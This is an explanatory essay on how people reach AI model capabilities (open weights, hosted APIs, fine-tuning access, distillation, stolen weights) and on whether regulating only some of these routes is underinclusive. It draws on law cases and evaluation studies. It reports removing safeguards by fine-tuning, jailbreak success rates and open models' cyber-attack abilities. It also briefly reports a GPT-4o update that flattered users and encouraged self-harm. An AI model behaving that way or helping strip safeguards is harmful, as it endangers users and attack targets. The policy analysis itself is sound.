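# Underinclusive regulation of AI capabilities by access route: open weights, fine-tuning access, hosted use and distillation

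## The routes by which people reach an AI model's capabilities

An access route is a way for a person to use an AI model's capabilities. Somebody who wants help finding flaws in computer code, for instance, can ask a chatbot, download a model and run it on their own machine, pay a company to train its model further on examples of such flaws, or rent chips and train a model themselves. Governments that want to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them have often regulated only one or two of these routes. Lawyers call a rule underinclusive when it doesn't cover some of the conduct that causes the harm it is meant to prevent. How much such a gap matters depends largely on technical facts about the routes, above all who controls the model while somebody is using it.

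### Models, weights and safeguards

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Its developers feed a network of connected nodes a large amount of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. These strengths, stored as numbers called model weights, determine what the model does, rather than rules written out by the developers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

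A model's weights are a set of files that cost far more to produce than to copy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars; the first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

Inference is the use of a model after training, when the program applies its weights to a new input and produces an output. This also takes computing power, though far less than training. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images, and changes its weights.

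Some safeguards against harm are built into a model's weights. Developers remove dangerous material from the training data, or fine-tune the model on human feedback so that it refuses certain requests. Other safeguards are separate software that a company runs around the model, such as filters that screen questions and answers, and monitors that look for signs of malicious use. A person who has only the weights gets the built-in safeguards but can run the model without the separate software. Fine-tuning can also weaken the built-in safeguards, since refusals are themselves a product of training.

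### Eight routes

The narrowest route is use inside the developer's own company. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, calls a system fully closed when nobody outside the developer, or outside one part of it, can access any component. At the extreme, outsiders do not know the system exists. The boundary of this category is not sharp, because a company can build an internal model into a public product. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright and the generative AI supply chain, gives the example of Google putting its own language model into Google Search.

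A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, and users reach it through an app or through a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. App users can do little more than ask questions and read the answers. The API allows more, and other businesses build products on it, so the chatbot on a shop's website may run on another company's model. In both cases, every request passes through servers the provider controls. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists safeguards this makes possible, including checks on who the customers are, monitoring for misuse and enforcement of usage policies. Control of the servers also lets a provider withdraw a model. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the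 company restored the earlier version.

Fine-tuning access lets customers train a hosted model further on their own data without receiving its weights. The provider runs the training and hosts the customised version. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes such services as more restrictive and more costly than fine-tuning one's own copy of a model, and as limited to what the developer chooses to implement. Its example is OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 as of January 2024, so the details will have changed. This route is hard to classify because the customer changes how the model behaves while the provider keeps possession of it.

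Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other businesses can run the model and sell access to it. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish specialised hosts, such as Together and Amazon Bedrock, from general cloud platforms on which a customer runs a model. In either case, the developer sees none of the requests by default. But a specialised host knows which models its customers are using, so it and the developer could agree on some form of monitoring. A company that did not build the model then exercises the control that a provider has over a hosted model.

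An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. "Open source" requires more than this. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note that many releases developers call open omit the training data or the full code, so nobody could rebuild the model from scratch. They regard the weights as the component that matters for governance, since anyone who has them can repurpose the model. Licences may forbid particular uses, but developers have limited means of enforcing them once someone has the files.

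Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher", so that the student acquires some of the teacher's capabilities. It requires a large enough collection of the teacher's outputs, which users can get from a hosted model, but no access to the teacher's weights. Developers distill their own models into smaller and cheaper versions, and outsiders can distill a competitor's model, which has led to disputes.

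Weights can also be stolen or leaked. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Weights have leaked, however. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, planning to publish the weights later, but Solaiman records that they leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Someone who stole the weights of a leading hosted model would have the same access as someone who had downloaded an open-weight one, but the stolen model would probably be more capable, and the thief would have no reputation or licence to worry about.

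Finally, people can rent chips from a cloud company, bringing either the weights of an existing model or the data and skill to train a new one. Training a leading model costs so much that most customers who want a powerful capability will find rented chips useful mainly for running or fine-tuning a model somebody else has trained. People therefore tend to combine this route with another. Solaiman notes that ordinary personal hardware is unlikely to handle large models, and renting removes that obstacle for anyone who can pay.

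The table shows who has control on each route. "Provider" means whichever business stands between the user and the model, and it is not always the developer.

| Route | Who holds the weights | What the user can change | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use inside the developer's company | The developer | Whatever the company lets its staff change, up to the weights themselves | The developer can monitor, refuse, limit, update and withdraw |
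| Hosted use | The provider | The requests, and any settings the interface offers | The provider can monitor, refuse, limit, update and withdraw |
| Fine-tuning access | The provider, which also keeps the customised version | The model's behaviour, through the training examples and within the limits of the service | As for hosted use; the provider can also screen the training examples |
| Hosting by a third party | The host, and anyone else with a copy | Whatever the host's service allows | The host can monitor, refuse, limit, update and withdraw its own service; the developer depends on the host's cooperation |
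| Open-weight download | Everyone who has downloaded them | The weights and all the software around them | The developer can publish a new version, and a repository can take the files down; neither can monitor, limit or recall existing copies |
| Distillation | The teacher's provider holds the teacher's weights; whoever trained the student holds the student's | Everything about the student, nothing about the teacher | The teacher's provider can monitor, refuse or limit requests while someone is collecting outputs; it has no hold on the finished student |
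| Theft of weights | The developer and the thief | Everything about the stolen copy | The developer keeps control of its own service and has none over the stolen copy |
| Renting chips | The customer | Everything about the model, nothing about the machines | The cloud company can refuse or end the rental, but may not know which model is running; the model's developer has no part in the transaction |

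### What sets open weights apart

Kapoor and colleagues name five properties that distinguish open-weight models from all others. Later writers have adopted the list, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) repeats it almost word for word.

The first property is broader access. A developer may try to choose who receives the weights, but recipients can pass them on, and Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's release of LLaMA 1 in March 2023 to show how hard such restrictions are to enforce. The remaining barriers are practical ones, namely expertise and computing power. The second property is greater customisation. Besides fine-tuning the model, a user can store its weights at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller machine, or remove parts of it. The third is local use, which lets a hospital or bank run the model on its own hardware without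 sending confidential data to anyone else.

The other two concern the developer, which can neither withdraw the model nor monitor or moderate what people do with it. In 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from the repository Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If the company had found the same faults in it as in GPT-4o, it could have published a corrected version and asked users to switch. Bengio and colleagues consider removing the files from a repository a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. A motivated person can still look for a copy elsewhere.

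These properties are also why people want open weights. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online community whose members run models on their own machines, found that members valued privacy, reliability, the chance to experiment and the ability to get round restrictions they regarded as censorship. A researcher examining a model's failures may well want the same freedom to change it as a person who means to misuse it.

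Some of the five properties of open weights have more exceptions than others. Access is broad only among people who have suitable hardware or the money to rent it. Fine-tuning services allow some customisation without open weights, and a specialised host can restore some monitoring when weights are open. The property with the fewest exceptions is that released weights can almost never be withdrawn, which makes releasing them a different kind of decision from launching a hosted service.

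### Release as a range

Almost everyone who has studied the release of AI models in detail either rejects the common division into "open" and "closed" or uses it with reservations. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls it a "false dichotomy", and Kapoor and colleagues, who use it, call it "reductive, but useful". Solaiman's gradient has six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open, where the training data and code are also public. Bengio and colleagues use seven, with a separate level for API access to fine-tuning.

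Developers can make further choices that apply at several of these levels. A developer can gate access, so that only approved people may use the service or download the files. It can also release a model in stages, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it published its GPT-2 language model in four sizes over nine months while it studied possible harms. Structured access means offering capabilities through controlled interfaces so that the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke permission. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces this idea to the researcher Toby Shevlane. Permissions can also differ by activity. *Policy Approaches*, a set of options from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes a regime that would set separate rules for who may run inference, who may fine-tune and who may build the model into other products.

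A model can also occupy more than one place on the scale. Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion both through its own website, DreamStudio, and as a download. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 as a hosted application and added an API seven months later.

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, represent openness as a number, *ω*, which runs from 0 for a model that the developer keeps off the market to 1 for one that is fully open. In their formula for the cost of running a released model, *α* is the model's final performance and *c* is the running cost per unit of performance. The developer pays *cα*(1 − *ω*) and the business that adapts the model pays *cαω*, so at *ω* = 0.25 the developer bears three quarters of the running cost. More openness leaves the total at *cα* but shifts it, along with the machines, to the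 people using the model. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a single number is an abstraction, and it hides the fact that the developer's control does not decline as evenly as its share of the cost. Zhang places the critical boundary at the point where weights become public. Before that point, a developer can still update filters, revoke access, watch usage or shut the system down. Afterwards, it can do none of these things to the copies people hold.

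All these scales describe decisions that a developer makes about its own model. They leave out theft, rented chips and distillation by an outsider because the developer does not choose those routes. A legislator who thinks only in terms of release will miss the bottom three rows of the table. One who regulates only hosted services will miss open-weight downloads as well, and a rule confined to published weights leaves out fine-tuning access, where a customer can also change the model. People who want a capability may be able to switch from a route that the law covers to one that it does not, though how easily they can do so varies by route.

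## What makes a rule underinclusive, and when that matters

A rule that covers only some access routes may still be a good rule. Whether it is depends on what harm the lawmakers wanted to prevent and how much of it will come through the routes the rule leaves out once it is in force.

### Coverage and purpose

The terms "underinclusive" and "overinclusive" became common largely through *The Equal Protection of the Laws*, a 1949 article by Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek. It concerns the clause of the US Constitution that forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. Taken literally, the clause would make most legislation impossible, since almost every law treats some group, such as truck owners or dentists, differently from everyone else. Tussman and tenBroek judged whether such distinctions were reasonable by looking at the law's purpose. A reasonable classification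 covers everyone in the same position with respect to that purpose, and nobody else.

A perfect rule covers all the conduct that causes the harm the legislature wants to prevent, and no other conduct. A rule is underinclusive if everything it covers is harmful but it leaves out some harmful conduct. It is overinclusive if it covers all the harmful conduct and some harmless conduct as well. India's Supreme Court adopted these definitions in *State of Gujarat v. Ambica Mills* (1974), available on Indian Kanoon. The court's example of overinclusiveness is Herod, who ordered the death of every boy born on a particular day because one of them would bring about his downfall.

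Often a rule misses some of the cases it should cover and covers others it shouldn't, which makes it both underinclusive and overinclusive. Tussman and tenBroek's example was the wartime removal of American citizens of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, which the government defended as a precaution against sabotage. The order applied to many loyal people. It also left out citizens of German and Italian ancestry, about whom the government could have made the same argument.

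A rule about AI can easily be both overinclusive and underinclusive. Suppose a law required official approval before anyone published the weights of a model above a certain size, to keep attackers from getting help with breaking into computers. The law would be overinclusive because it would cover a large open-weight model that is good only at translation and helps no attacker. It would also miss hosted models that do help attackers, which makes it underinclusive. The law would serve its aim when it covered a large open-weight model that is good at finding flaws in code.

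The philosopher of law Frederick Schauer argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that some misfit is unavoidable because every rule generalises. In one of his examples, a restaurant bans dogs because they tend to annoy customers. The ban shuts out well-behaved dogs and does nothing about other nuisances. A ban on annoying the customers would match the owner's reason exactly, but staff would have to decide in every case what counts as annoying, and nobody could tell in advance whom they would turn away. A rule is useful because people can apply it without going back to its reason each time, but this means it will sometimes produce the wrong result. Underinclusiveness alone is therefore a weak criticism of a rule on access routes. The critic also has to show that the gap lets through enough harm to matter.

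### How the verdict depends on the purpose

Whether a rule is underinclusive depends on its purpose as well as its coverage, so the same rule can be underinclusive for one purpose and well fitted to another. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) criticises restrictions on open-weight models on the assumption that they exist to stop malicious people from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning. It cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues used as few as ten training examples to remove safeguards from both the open-weight model Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. A law that restricts the publication of weights but does not cover fine-tuning access therefore deals with only one of the ways to remove safeguards, and is plainly underinclusive if its purpose is to prevent their removal.

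The answer changes if the rule's purpose is to prevent irreversible releases. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* accepts that users can strip the protections from a hosted model through its fine-tuning service, but treats the result as irreversible only where the weights are public. A provider that discovers what a customer has done can delete the customised model and close the account. A rule with this purpose can therefore omit fine-tuning access without being underinclusive. A rule that covers only publication still leaves a gap, because stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones and the rule does not protect a company's servers from theft.

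A government might also want investigators to be able to trace an attack. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) points out that this becomes difficult once weights are public, because users can disable watermarks (hidden marks that identify a model's output) and no provider keeps a record of what they do. That aim would give lawmakers a reason to treat open weights more strictly than a hosted model, even if both helped an attacker equally.

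Critics and defenders of a rule on open weights may therefore agree on all the technical facts and still disagree about whether it is underinclusive. Defenders should avoid defining the rule's purpose by restating its terms, because any rule fits a purpose defined that way. For example, a ban on publishing weights fits perfectly if its purpose is to stop people from publishing weights.

Courts run into this problem when a statute doesn't state its purpose clearly. In *Superintendent and Remembrancer of Legal Affairs vs Girish Kumar Navalakha*, a judgment of India's Supreme Court, Mathew (1975) described two methods. A court can look for the purpose the legislature most probably had, or it can accept any permissible purpose the statute might plausibly serve. Mathew preferred the second method for economic regulation, and acknowledged that its reach depends on a court's "imaginative power and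 its devotion to the theory of judicial restraint". This second method suits judges who don't want to overrule a legislature on policy, but it is of little use for judging whether a rule works, since an inventive reader can find a purpose to fit almost any coverage. A fairer test is to take the purpose from what the lawmakers said they wanted to prevent, and only then look at what the rule covers.

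### Weak enforcement, unfairness and arbitrage

People sometimes call a rule underinclusive when their complaint is really about weak enforcement, where the rule covers the harmful conduct but officials fail to stop it. In the Indian case, which concerned foreign-exchange offences, Mathew recorded that a new enforcement directorate handled 832 cases between May 1956 and about 1957 but could prosecute only 32. Evidence that would satisfy a criminal court was hard to get, partly because foreign banks did not have to hand over their customers' statements. The law already covered all 832 suspects, so widening it would not have helped. The government instead gave the directorate power to impose penalties itself for some of the offences. Similarly, if officials can't discover who has published a forbidden set of weights, extending the ban to fine-tuning services won't help them find out.

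The accused in the same case did call the law underinclusive, because people who had broken certain other provisions could get off with a penalty from the directorate while the accused had to face a criminal court. But the law punished both groups, and no harmful conduct escaped it. Their complaint was about unfairness, which equality law also calls underinclusiveness when a legislature leaves people out of a benefit. For preventing misuse, a rule is underinclusive only if it lets harm through. Business competitors often complain of unfairness too. If a government inspected only one of two companies that host the same model, the inspected company could reasonably object. Yet if its rival screened customers just as carefully, the public would be in no more danger than if the government inspected both.

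A business engages in regulatory arbitrage when it responds to a rule by rearranging its affairs to escape it, while carrying on in substance as before. A developer would be doing this if it published a model's weights only because the law placed duties on hosted models. Arbitrage requires a gap in the rule, but a gap can exist for years without anyone using it. Users can also move from a regulated route to an unregulated one without thinking about the law. For example, someone whose request a hosted chatbot refuses may download another model instead. If the chatbot refused because a rule required it to, the user's move is called displacement.

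### How much harm comes back

Some gaps let little harm through, as in *Ambica Mills*. The law in that case required employers in the state of Gujarat to hand over wages that workers had left unclaimed for three years, so that the state could spend the money on workers' welfare if nobody came forward. It covered every factory and every tram or bus company, but other businesses only if they employed more than 50 people. The High Court of Gujarat thought the exclusion of small businesses was arbitrary, since the size of the sum made no difference to whether wages were unclaimed. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that small businesses would have little to hand over and many kept no proper records, so collecting the money might have cost more than it brought in.

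A gap is partial when some users switch to the route left open and others give up, so the rule prevents less harm than it seems to. A gap is self-defeating when enough users switch to a more dangerous route to cancel the rule's benefit or make matters worse.

A short formula helps to tell these cases apart:

net reduction in harm = *e* · *a* · (1 − *d* · *s*)

Here *a* is the harm that came through the regulated route before the rule, and *e* is the share of it that the rule stops, so *e* · *a* is the harm stopped on that route. A share *d* of the stopped users switch to another route, and *s* is how much harm they can do there relative to the old route. If they can do only half as much, *s* is 0.5. The harm that returns is *e* · *a* · *d* · *s*, and subtracting that from *e* · *a* gives the formula.

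As an invented example, suppose a dangerous capability causes 100 units of harm a year, 80 of them through the regulated route (*a* = 80). The rule stops 90% of that harm (*e* = 0.9), or 72 units. Half of the stopped users switch to another route (*d* = 0.5), where they are 60% as successful as before (*s* = 0.6). This brings back 72 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6 units of harm, so the net reduction is 50.4 units. An official who counted only harm through the regulated route would report a reduction of 72.

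The table keeps *a* and *e* the same and varies what the stopped users do. All the figures are invented.

| What the stopped users do | *d* | *s* | *d* · *s* | Net reduction | Harm left, from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give up | 0 | – | 0 | 72 | 28 |
| Half switch, with less success | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 50.4 | 49.6 |
| All switch, with equal success | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Most switch, with more success | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −14.4 | 114.4 |

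Even if everyone the rule blocks gives up, 28 units of harm remain. Eight come through the regulated route despite the rule, and the other 20 were already coming through other routes before the rule took effect. So a gap is harmless only if little harm came through it beforehand and few people can use it effectively afterwards.

Since *d* is a share, it can't be larger than 1, so *d* · *s* can exceed 1 only if *s* does. Displacement can therefore make a rule worse than no rule only where the new route lets people do more damage than the old one. When *d* · *s* exceeds 1, stricter enforcement adds to the harm. In the last row of the table, halving *e* to 0.45 would halve the increase in harm, from 14.4 units to 7.2.

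The value of *s* depends on which way people move. Somebody who leaves a hosted model for an open-weight one escapes the provider's usage limits and monitoring, which pushes *s* up. They may not have to remove the model's built-in safeguards either, which pushes it up further. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable such safeguards. But the open-weight model may also be less capable or too difficult for the user to set up, which pushes *s* down, and the net effect will differ between pairs of routes. A provider can monitor somebody who moves the other way. Other things being equal, a rule that covers only hosted models is therefore more likely to defeat itself than one that covers only open weights, provided that hosting companies do watch for misuse.

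The formula's result depends on how *d* is measured. Counting users assumes that each stopped user caused the same amount of harm, but the most dangerous users may also be the most determined to switch. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people caused the 72 units of stopped harm, that ten of them caused 54 of those units, and that those ten all switch while the other ninety give up. Counting users gives *d* = 0.1 and, with *s* at 0.6, a net reduction of about 67.7 units. Weighting users by harm gives *d* = 54/72, or 0.75, and the true reduction of 39.6 units. A survey showing that most users stay away from the unregulated route would therefore be weak evidence that a rule works.

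The formula also describes a single moment. Both *d* and *s* may rise as more people learn which route the rule doesn't cover, or as the models on that route improve.

### The defence that reform may go one step at a time

Legislators who know that a rule has gaps often defend it by saying that they have to start somewhere. American courts have long accepted this defense for laws that regulate business, but they are less forgiving when a law restricts speech.

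The U.S. Supreme Court's *Railway Express Agency, Inc. et al. v. New York* (1949) is a leading authority on underinclusive rules. New York City banned advertising vehicles because they distracted drivers and pedestrians, but it let businesses advertise their own goods and services on their delivery trucks. Railway Express ran about 1,900 trucks in the city and sold space on their sides for posters, such as advertisements for Camel cigarettes and a circus. After the city's courts convicted and fined it, the company argued that a poster is equally distracting whoever owns the truck. Justice William O. Douglas, writing for the Court, replied that the local authorities might well have concluded that businesses advertising their own wares caused less of a problem, and that the judges did not know enough to contradict them. The Court also found it irrelevant that the city allowed far more distracting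 displays in Times Square, because equal protection did not require that "all evils of the same genus be eradicated or none at all".

Justice Robert Jackson voted the same way but was much less comfortable with the argument. He noted that a cigarette dealer's truck could lawfully carry the same poster that Railway Express could not, and that nobody claimed the forbidden advertisements were more dangerous than the permitted ones. He also thought partial rules were politically dangerous, because officials who may pick out a few people to regulate escape the anger they would face if they imposed the same rule on everyone. He upheld the ban because he thought doing something for hire was really different from doing it for oneself.

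In *Williamson v. Lee Optical*, Douglas (1955) took the same approach to an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting or replacing lenses without a prescription. The law exempted sellers of ready-to-wear glasses, who also supplied lenses without an eye examination (PastPaperHero's study guide to the case). Douglas held that a law need not be "in every respect logically consistent with its aims" and that "reform may take one step at a time", starting with the part of the problem that seems most acute to the legislature. The Court quoted that phrase again in *City of New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976, reproduced by Princeton University). New Orleans had removed the newer pushcart food vendors from an area and let the older ones stay, and the Court accepted that a city could begin with the businesses that had less to lose. In *Romero v. Hodgson* (1970, available from CounselStack), a federal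 court remarked that underinclusive classifications had proved especially resistant to challenge.

Mathew gave two good reasons for this patience. An administration may be unable to handle everything at once, and a legislature may be unsure whether its policy is wise, so requiring it to apply the policy everywhere or nowhere would make experiments impossible. He also quoted Tussman and tenBroek's article on how hard it is to foresee "what evasions might develop" when a law first takes effect. For AI, this reasoning supports regulating the route that looks most dangerous, watching where people go, and extending the rule if necessary.

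The court decisions, however, settle only whether a partial law is valid. In *Railway Express*, the U.S. Supreme Court said it would not weigh the evidence on whether the ban was sound, so its approval is no evidence that the streets became safer. If the cigarette company had moved all its posters to cigarette dealers' trucks, and those trucks had driven through the same traffic, *d* and *s* would both have been 1 and the ban would have achieved nothing.

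The defence also assumes that the legislature can still take the second step after seeing the results of the first. With traffic rules it usually can, because if the posters turn up on other trucks, the city can ban them there too. With a law that covers only hosted models, it may not be able to. Officials will find it hard to see that harm has moved to models people run on their own machines, and restricting downloads later won't remove the copies already made. A law that begins with open weights leaves more room for a second step, since many of the people it displaces will turn to hosted models and fine-tuning services, which a later law can still reach. But restricting open weights comes too late for any model whose weights are already public, and if those models are good enough for an attacker's purposes, the order of the steps will make little difference.

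## When two routes count as equivalent: open weights and fine-tuning access

Two access routes are functionally equivalent if they give the same person the same harmful capability at similar cost and with a similar chance of being stopped. In practice, open weights and fine-tuning access can give a user much the same capability, but a company can detect a fine-tuning customer and cut them off, which nobody can do to a person who has downloaded the weights. Critics can object that a law regulating open weights first achieves almost nothing until it also covers fine-tuning access, because customers of a fine-tuning service can strip away a model's safeguards too, but this objection depends on the two routes being functionally equivalent.

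### The equivalence argument

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026), Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, concludes that restricting the distribution of weights addresses "one vector of the fine-tuning problem while leaving the more fundamental vulnerability untouched", because fine-tuning services expose hosted models to the same tampering as open weights. He thinks most commercial providers offer such services. He sees a related gap in European guidelines. People who modify a model take on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant, and removing safeguards takes far too little computing power to count.

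His reasoning can support an argument in five steps:

1. The rule aims to keep a harmful capability from malicious users.
2. Open weights and fine-tuning access both give them that capability.
3. The rule covers only open weights.
4. Malicious users can switch to fine-tuning access cheaply.
5. The rule therefore largely fails.

Gomes claims less than the five-step version does. He accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and says only that displacement may cancel the gain if governments offer no supervised alternative. The five-step version is still useful because it shows what would have to be true for the gap to defeat the rule.

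His evidence that both routes supply the capability is an experiment by Qi and colleagues, who stripped the safeguards from the hosted model GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20. This is good evidence that a hosted model was vulnerable, but GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the experiment doesn't show what a provider would catch today.

His evidence on switching is weaker. He cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. He also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. These examples show people evading restrictions by turning to public chatbots and black-market hardware, but his argument depends on people moving from open weights to fine-tuning services. Employees who break an office policy also risk much less than attackers who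 give a company their payment details and incriminating training examples.

Whether a fine-tuning service can replace downloading the weights depends on how much capability users end up with, how much money and skill they need, how likely anyone is to notice, whether anyone can withdraw access afterwards, and how many people one successful user can supply.

| | Open-weight download | Fine-tuning access |
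|---|---|---|
| Capability reached | That of the best downloadable model, usually some months behind the best hosted ones | That of the models the provider opens to fine-tuning, minus whatever its filters block |
| Cost and skill | Hardware or rented chips; little skill if somebody else has already modified the model | A small fee, but each customer has to prepare a training job |
| Chance of detection | No provider sees the training or the use | The provider can inspect the training examples and later requests |
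| Withdrawal | Practically impossible | The provider can delete the customised model and close the account |
| Users reached | Everyone who downloads a modified copy | The customer, and anyone who shares the account |

### How much capability each route gives

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous attackers could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They produced a version of gpt-oss-120b that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept about the same capabilities. They then trained it further to make it as good as possible at either biology or hacking.

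The main comparison was with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models. The biology tests used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to approximate the most an attacker could get from a hosted model by evading its safeguards. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three tests. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight rival with web browsing.

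In cybersecurity, the extra training made hardly any difference. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on hacking puzzles, and no model, including o3, got through any of five simulated networks without hints. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. Even in biology, most of the improvement came from ending the refusals and web browsing.

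This suggests that an attacker's capability depends mainly on how good the original model was, so comparing the two routes means comparing the models each one offers. In August 2025, somebody who could fine-tune a hosted model as strong as o3, and whose customised version got past the provider's filters, would probably have done at least as well as somebody who downloaded gpt-oss. On capability alone, the argument for equivalence was strong at that time, provided that a company was willing to sell fine-tuning access to a model that good.

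OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the study's method under a nondisclosure agreement. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine, and judged that the company had at least partly dealt with all six urgent ones. METR was still concerned that OpenAI would not publish its criteria for "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI had placed o3 below that level even though the model had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so scoring below o3 is less reassuring than it sounds. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

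Hosted models overtook o3 long ago, and open-weight models have followed at a distance. Researchers usually measure that distance as a lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a hosted one. On the research institute Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models*, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated on 29 May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January. The gap on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

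*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers only cybersecurity. The institute gave models 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty, the hardest of which normally require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, did about as well at every level as the best hosted models of four months earlier. The institute also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a hosted model released almost seven months before it. For most of 2025, the institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months. It gives the network result less weight than the tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated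 the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

Later estimates vary. Epoch AI's Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives that figure for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models could slip to nine months behind because of tighter export rules and better defences against distillation. But Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind as of 3 December. The spread is not surprising, since the estimates use different tests and some cover only cybersecurity, but it is a reason not to write any particular lag into law.

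For any one kind of harm, the lag matters only until open-weight models are good enough to cause it. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before its developer was due to publish the weights. According to CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable hosted models completed it in six and seven of ten. A patient attacker with a weakly defended target could therefore have used either kind of model. On a set of 41 real software flaws, however, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best hosted models achieved it for 20 of the flaws on average, so the routes were not equivalent for that purpose.

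The difference may not have lasted long. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete attacks without human help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but researchers elsewhere also found serious capabilities. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 of computing power.

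All these comparisons overstate what a malicious customer can get from hosted models. CAISI tested American hosted models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full capability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attempts failed against Anthropic's own hosted models. A fine-tuning customer can weaken the safeguards inside a model, but the provider's filters may still apply to the customised version. A malicious customer can therefore get less help from a stronger hosted model than from a weaker open-weight one.

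### Cost, skill and resistance to tampering

Both routes cost little money. Wallace and colleagues assumed a computing budget for pushing a model's abilities as far as possible, and an attacker who only wants the model to stop refusing needs a tiny fraction of that. Running an open-weight model doesn't cost much either. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with hosted models from Anthropic.

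Skill matters more, and a lack of it makes switching harder than the argument implies. People with very little skill don't need to fine-tune an open-weight model, since they can download one that somebody else has already modified. To use a fine-tuning service instead, they would have to assemble training examples, submit a job and check that it had worked. People who can already fine-tune their own copy of a model would find the service easier, because the provider supplies the machines.

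Developers of open-weight models can try to make misuse harder by building safeguards that are difficult to remove. Casper and colleagues write that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most hope to make removing them sufficiently laborious. That might deter amateurs but won't stop a group with money and time, and if such a group publishes its modified model, amateurs no longer have to remove the safeguards themselves.

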